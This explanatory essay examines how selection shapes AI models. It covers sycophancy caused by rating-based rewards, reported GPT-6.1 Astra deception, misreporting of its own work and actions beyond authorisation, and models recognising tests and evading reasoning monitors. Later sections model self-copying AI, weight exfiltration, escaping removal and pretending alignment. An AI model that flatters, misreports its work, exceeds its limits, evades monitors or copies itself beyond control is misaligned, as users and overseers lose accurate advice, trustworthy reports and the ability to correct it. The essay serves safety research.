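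OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w in the total and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2w. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.4.

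User approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, and it also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's general instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if user tests looked good.

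The case shows that selection for approval can affect a product used by millions of people, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its account gives no results for a version without the new reward. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A rating records only the user's first reaction, and a user may like being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, then regret the advice a year later.

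### Why did GPT-4o come back?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. Some had become attached to its people-pleasing style (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, some users were building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

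OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for six months, but this is only one case and could be an accident. People had been using GPT-4o since May 2024, so they might have missed any model they knew equally well. Some also wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model. OpenAI (2026) reported when it announced the final retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This shows that users' attachment didn't keep the model in wide use, though the figure probably understates how many people liked it, since many users never change the default model and free users could not choose GPT-4o after its return.

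Later models provide stronger evidence of selection. OpenAI acknowledged that users' praise for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. Developers can thus pass a trait on to new models through redesign, even when the model that had it is retired. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 itself left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026.

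Users' campaign to keep GPT-4o is some evidence of selection for warmth, but not for self-preservation, since none of these accounts describes the model trying to prevent its own retirement. To establish a general pattern, researchers would need to compare many products of similar capability, price and age to see whether the warmer ones stayed in use longer.

### A model shelved for exceeding its limits

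Developers also select against traits, sometimes at considerable expense. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

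GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting when a task gets hard. If the two are linked, selection for finishing tasks could increase unauthorised action, including power-seeking, as a correlated response.

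Earlier results show that the link is not fixed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports tests of whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. GPT-6 Astra was therefore more capable than Sol and better at staying within its limits, while the next model was more capable still but worse at this. These are the company's own tests, and two comparisons can't establish a trend, but they suggest that training methods matter as well as capability.

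OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable models after other security incidents, and by then had resumed it with the models cut off from the internet. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) for GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. The card describes both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work.

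The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore delayed a more capable model but didn't ensure that its replacement would report more honestly than the model already on sale. OpenAI also hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Those versions could still inherit some of GPT-6.1's faults.

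### How tests can favour hidden misbehaviour

Even in the breeder scenario, where people choose which systems to reproduce, they can only reject the faults they find. Suppose that a developer has 100 candidate models. Ninety behave well, eight misbehave openly, and two misbehave only when they think nobody is checking. A test rejects 90% of the open offenders, 5% of the hidden ones and none of the others:

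| Type of model | Before the test | Expected number after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 90 | 90 |
| Misbehaves openly | 8 | 0.8 |
| Misbehaves only when unobserved | 2 | 1.9 |

The test is useful because it reduces the share of misbehaving models from 10% to about 3%. But models that hide their misconduct now make up 70% of the misbehaving models, up from 20%. A developer who sees almost no open misconduct among the models that pass could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

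In this example the test changes the proportions without making any model more secretive. Training against the test can also make a model more secretive. If a penalty depends on detection, a model can avoid it by behaving well or by making its misconduct harder to detect. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for signs of bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide those intentions while it continues to misbehave.

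According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor written reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores on alignment tests to mean that developers are losing ground. He may be right, but the scores can't show whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. They also don't show that selection caused the increase in recognition, since a more capable model may be better at noticing that a situation is artificial.

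Developers can reduce the problem by reserving some tests that they don't use to train models or choose between them. If a model's misconduct falls in the tests used for training but not in the reserved ones, the model has probably learned to pass tests rather than to behave well. Checks on real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they may find a fault only after it has done harm.

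### Capability, approval and survival

The pressure towards capability is the easiest to see, because companies advertise how capable their models are. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison was imperfect, since Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, but it shows that OpenAI expects customers to pay for ability relative to cost. This pressure favours general models where they are worth their extra cost compared with specialists.

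Ratings, user trials and subscribers' complaints create pressure for models to please people. The sycophancy case is the best evidence that this pressure can change a model's behaviour, and the models that followed GPT-4o are the best evidence that it can influence later generations. It can also conflict with capability, because a model that agrees with a wrong answer is less useful to someone who needs the right one.

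None of these cases shows selection for self-preservation. The closest is GPT-4o, whose popularity delayed its removal. A similar case would show such selection if the model encouraged users to protest against its retirement, the protests kept it in service, and its developer then trained a successor on the same conversations. The GPT-4o case provides evidence only for the second step, though the others are easy to imagine. To detect the first step, developers could check whether models plead to be kept when users mention their retirement. They could also remove conversations in which this happens from their training data.

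## What would change if AI systems copied themselves?

Today, a model stays in use only while a developer, or someone else with its weights, chooses to run it. An AI system that could copy itself, obtain its own computing power and avoid removal could keep running without anyone's approval. A trait could then spread because it helped the system multiply, even if no developer or customer wanted it.

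AI systems that copied themselves would fit what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the ecosystem scenario, which they contrast with the breeder scenario. In the ecosystem scenario, systems succeed by persisting and spreading, according to an article republished by Stuff. According to the abstract at The Living Library, such selection will produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

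### What the scenario requires

Copying alone is not enough, since exact copies give selection nothing to choose between. Rana and Singh list five properties that regulators should look for in an AI system:

1. It can create new instances of itself without a person's approval.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later instances.
3. Some process changes these features, such as fine-tuning or the agent rewriting its own instructions.
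4. Some variants do better than others, for example by earning more or by avoiding detection.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or a cloud computing account.

The first four correspond to reproduction, heritability, variation and fitness differences in Lewontin's scheme, and the fifth gives the system access to resources. Evolution doesn't require the weights to change. An agent could rent servers, install copies of itself and give each copy its notes on what got earlier copies shut down. If the copies revise these notes and pass them on, the notes can evolve.

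Current language models mostly lack the first property. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes them as systems that persist without reproducing, because developers retrain and update them but the models have no offspring. He also shows that a living thing can produce a lineage that evolves separately from it. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped the body's controls and now spread from animal to animal.

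### Parasites and test evasion in digital evolution

Researchers have watched programs evolve without anyone choosing which ones reproduced. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Random errors introduced variation, and the system deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up.

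Parasites soon evolved. One had only 45 instructions and no copying procedure of its own, so it used a neighbouring program's. Because it was shorter, it could copy itself faster. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs became *hyper-parasites*, which used a parasite's processing time to copy themselves.

Tierra supports the prediction that open selection produces cheats, but it also shows that self-copying need not favour general capability. Its parasites gained an advantage by losing the ability to copy themselves without a host. Another Tierra program could still copy itself unaided, but used only 22 instructions, about a quarter of its ancestor's length. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that a replicator can also be dangerous without being intelligent, giving the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

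Self-copying programs can also evolve greater ability if the environment rewards it. In Avida, a later system, researchers can give programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported in 2003 that the most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only the most complex one did.

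Avida's programs also evolved to behave differently when tested. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first but later rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

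Ofria responded by giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Programs then evolved to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had about an even chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

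These programs had no concept of a test, so deception in this sense needs neither intelligence nor a motive. Faster copying spread unnoticed in Avida for a while, because the test removed only the programs that copied quickly while being tested. This bears on Boudry and Friederich's doubt that selfishness could grow over generations without breeders noticing. But the spread depended on the programs copying themselves outside the test. If a developer makes every copy, a model gains nothing from being able to copy itself quickly.

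### Why imperfect control favours escape

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that unless control over reproduction is perfect, any attempt at it will select most strongly for the ability to escape it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way, and pesticides for resistant insects.

For example, suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI system are easy to find and one is hard to find. All of them double every week. At the end of each week, defenders remove 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The easy ones therefore change by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per week, and the hard ones by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6:

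| Week | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 328 | 10 | 338 |
| 9 | 134 | 69 | 203 |
| 10 | 107 | 110 | 217 |
| 15 | 35 | 1,153 | 1,188 |

For nine weeks the defenders seem to be winning, but by week 15 there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to find. The removals caused the shift towards hard-to-find copies. Without removals, both kinds would have doubled every week, and the hard-to-find copies would have remained one in 1,001.

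Imperfect control is still much better than none, because without removals there would be about 33 million copies by week 15. Both kinds would even die out if the defenders removed more than half of the hard-to-find copies each week. The centre's demand for "absolute and complete" control over reproduction is stricter than this example requires, though a wide safety margin makes sense because new variants could be harder still to find.

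Boudry accepts the mechanism but doubts that it would end in catastrophe. He considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to self-copying AI, and some of them alter their own code to avoid detection. But defenders have kept up for decades, updating their software long before a virus could infect every computer. He expects a similar arms race with AI, in which people use well-behaved systems to hunt down the others. He adds that parasites in nature rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

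The history of computer viruses shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but it is weaker evidence about systems that could improve by themselves. Even viruses that alter their own code usually change their appearance rather than gain new abilities. Boudry also acknowledges that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, which is an exception to his point about nature. He thinks AI would be different because self-copying systems would have to compete with domesticated AI. That competition protects people only if the domesticated systems are capable enough and remain under control.

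### How close are AI systems to copying themselves?

Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which models exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that this self-copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Models can already do many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves in controlled settings. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests four stages of this process: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, installing them on new machines, and keeping them running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Developers have since released much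 more capable models, so the best models of 2026 can probably complete more of the steps.

Outside a laboratory, some steps are much harder. Cloud companies check customers' identities. A copy needs a steady income to pay its bills, and it has to keep running while people look for it. The most capable models also need many specialised chips, and their developers guard the weights. A small open model avoids both of these obstacles but is less able to deal with the others.

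A population of self-copying AI systems may die out even if each step of copying usually succeeds, and a moderate improvement in each step could make it grow instead. If copying takes five steps and a system has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, the whole attempt works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A copy that makes two attempts before someone removes it then leaves about 0.66 successors on average, and the population dies out. If the success rate for each step rises to 95%, the whole attempt works about 77% of the time and each copy leaves about 1.5 successors, so the population grows.

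### How selection could favour helping people

Self-copying systems would not necessarily evolve to harm people. Rainey points out that separate lineages can become partners if cooperation helps both, as in biological symbiosis, although such partnerships often need ways to punish or exclude cheats. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when selection would favour helpful behaviour.

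Their model concerns *lineages*, groups of AI copies that share an inherited policy, such as those made with the same training recipe. In each generation, a copy is either *aligned*, using some of its resources to help people and the rest to reproduce, or *self-directed*, using everything to reproduce. The lineage's inherited trait is f, the share of its copies that are aligned.

Copies in a lineage often share weights, data centres and power supplies, so one failure can disable them all. The copies may then need people to restore them, for example by repairing a software fault. If people restore only the copies that have helped them, alignment protects a lineage after a failure, even though it reduces the lineage's growth in normal times.

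Suppose each generation has a 0.9 probability of being normal and a 0.1 probability of a shared failure. In a normal generation, each self-directed system leaves 3 copies and each aligned system leaves 2. After a shared failure, aligned systems still leave 2 copies each, but self-directed systems leave none. A lineage with an aligned share of f therefore multiplies by 3 − f in a normal generation and by 2f after a failure.

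Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average *logarithm* of growth:

I(f) = 0.9 log(3 − f) + 0.1 log(2f)

This is highest where its slope is zero, at 0.1/f = 0.9/(3 − f), which gives f = 0.3. The table shows how much different lineages grow over nine normal generations and one failure:

| Aligned share (f) | Growth in a normal generation | Growth after a failure | Total growth over ten generations |
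|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 3 | × 0 | × 0 |
| 0.1 | × 2.9 | × 0.2 | × 2,901 |
| 0.3 | × 2.7 | × 0.6 | × 4,575 |
| 0.5 | × 2.5 | × 1 | × 3,815 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 1,024 |

Self-directed copies leave more offspring on average (2.7 per generation, compared with 2), but a lineage made up only of them disappears at the first failure.

Now suppose that AI systems can partly restore themselves, so that self-directed copies leave 1 copy after a failure instead of none, while aligned copies still leave 2. A lineage with aligned share f then multiplies by 1 + f after a failure, and average growth is highest at f = 0. Over the same ten generations, a fully self-directed lineage multiplies by 19,683, and one with an aligned share of 0.3 multiplies by about 9,900. People still give aligned copies extra help after a failure, but that help no longer makes up for their slower growth in normal times.

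Selection favours alignment only if people direct some of their help specifically to aligned copies. If aligned systems make people richer and people then build more data centres for every kind of AI, self-directed lineages gain just as much without spending resources on helping people.

### How accurate must people be, and how dependent the AI?

The example assumes that people never restore a self-directed copy. In the general model, people restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. If people help only after failures, the share that selection favours is

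f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Here p is the probability of a failure, and c is the share of normal reproduction that alignment uses up, which is 1/3 in the example. The last quantity, a, is the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it.

The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the effect of people mistakenly restoring self-directed copies, and the third subtracts the effect of the AI restoring itself. With p = 0.1, c = 1/3, s = 1 and a = 0, the favoured share is again 0.3. If people's accuracy falls to 90%, the share drops to about 0.19, and at 80% accuracy it reaches zero.

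Lo and Zhao derive two limits from this formula. If the AI cannot restore itself at all, selection favours some alignment only when

s > [(1 − p)c + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

If people's targeting is perfect, it favours some alignment only when

a < p / [(1 − p)c]

The next table compares the example with a case in which failures are rarer and helping people takes up less of an AI's resources:

| | p = 0.1, c = 1/3 | p = 0.02, c = 0.1 |
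|---|---|---|
| Favoured share in the best case (s = 1, a = 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy people must exceed if the AI cannot restore itself | 80% | about 86% |
| Self-restoration at which alignment disappears, as a share of people's capacity | 33% | about 20% |

So alignment can disappear long before AI systems can recover from failures as well as people can restore them. In the second version of the example, self-restoration accounts for one copy and people's help adds one more for aligned systems, so a = 1, which is three times the limit.

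Selection can also remove the conditions that favour alignment. A lineage might make its own backups instead of helping people. In the example, alignment uses a third of normal reproduction and brings 2 copies after a failure. If using the same third for backups would produce more than 2 copies, selection favours backups and alignment drops to zero. Selection would then favour self-preservation, meaning traits that help a system survive without people's support.

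Growth alone can have a similar effect. If people can restore only a fixed amount of AI, each copy gets less help as the AI population grows, so *a* rises even though the AI is no better at restoring itself.

People may also stop directing their help carefully. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but the alignment it encourages may benefit everyone, including people who don't check. Lo and Zhao show that selection among people eliminates the habit of checking unless those who check gain something extra. Even then, the habit can survive only if enough people already have it.

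Rewards in normal times offer a stronger incentive than rescue after failures. If people target these rewards perfectly, and the rewards at least replace what alignment uses up, full alignment becomes the favoured strategy, however rare failures are. In the example, each aligned copy would then leave 3 copies in normal times, as many as a self-directed one, and would still do better after a failure.

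### Why some alignment may not be enough

The share of alignment that is best for an AI lineage may be too small for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. If these effects have no upper limit, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share exceeds

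f_req = β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

where β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity.

In the example with p = 0.1 and c = 1/3, suppose that targeting is perfect and that the AI's ability to restore itself is a tenth of people's. The favoured share is then 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. If aligned activity does five times as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share is about 0.17 (1/6), so both populations grow. If the good and the harm are equal, the required share is 0.5. Selection would still maintain an aligned share of 0.21, but the human population would eventually shrink towards zero.

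In this model, AI can drive people to extinction only if it can also outgrow the human population without human help. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population becomes less able to restore AI systems, and further failures reduce the AI population until people recover.

When AI can restore itself, which of the two outcomes occurs may depend on chance. A larger human population can provide more help, which favours alignment and lets the population grow further, while a shrinking population has the opposite effect. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations. Failures in the early generations helped people by slowing the growth of AI.

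### What penalties select for

People could also reduce the reproduction of systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI in a version of the model without shared failures. Helping people uses 10% of an AI's reproduction, pretending to help uses 15%, and operating outside human control uses 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the helpful and the openly self-directed copies. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what an unpenalised self-directed copy would achieve:

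| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty is too weak to deter self-directed behaviour. With a larger one, helpful systems lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending to be helpful becomes more successful.

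This qualifies the warning that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape. In the model, a moderate penalty favours real compliance even though evaluators make mistakes. The model also suggests that the evaluators' accuracy matters more than the severity of the penalty. If evaluators misjudged 5% of copies instead of 10%, helpful systems would do best under any penalty above about 11%. But penalties favour helpful systems only because pretending uses more resources than helping. If pretending used less than 10%, no penalty would make helpful systems the most successful type.

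The effect of penalties may not last once control ends. Suppose that helping people lowers an AI system's reproduction by 5% per generation, that nothing rewards this help any more, and that AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. In that time, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs keep many of the friendly traits that people bred into their ancestors. AI systems could keep such traits too, but only for a limited time if the traits slowed their reproduction.

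### How much can the model tell us?

The model shows that selection among self-copying systems can favour helping people, so open competition doesn't always have to favour selfish behaviour. It can't show how likely that is, because Lo and Zhao have no data on how often failures disable whole lineages. They describe their limits as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose, assuming that AI could not restore itself, and selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal reproduction raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, so they aren't probabilities of survival.

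The insurance effect also depends on copies of a lineage behaving independently, so that some help people while others don't. Copies with the same weights may all respond to a situation in the same way. If they do, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example with p = 0.1, c = 1/3 and perfect targeting, alignment then disappears once the AI's ability to restore itself exceeds about 3% of people's ability to restore it, instead of 33%. This is a serious weakness because exact copying is one of the main ways AI differs from living things.

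Selection may also work too slowly for the long-run results to matter. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, the aligned share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to its long-run value. With 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years. Companies and governments would change their rules many times in that period.

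Researchers could still test some of the assumptions before self-copying systems exist. They could use records of security flaws and data-centre failures to find out how often many copies of a model fail at the same time. They could also look at whether operators then restore the most helpful systems first or the ones that earn the most money.
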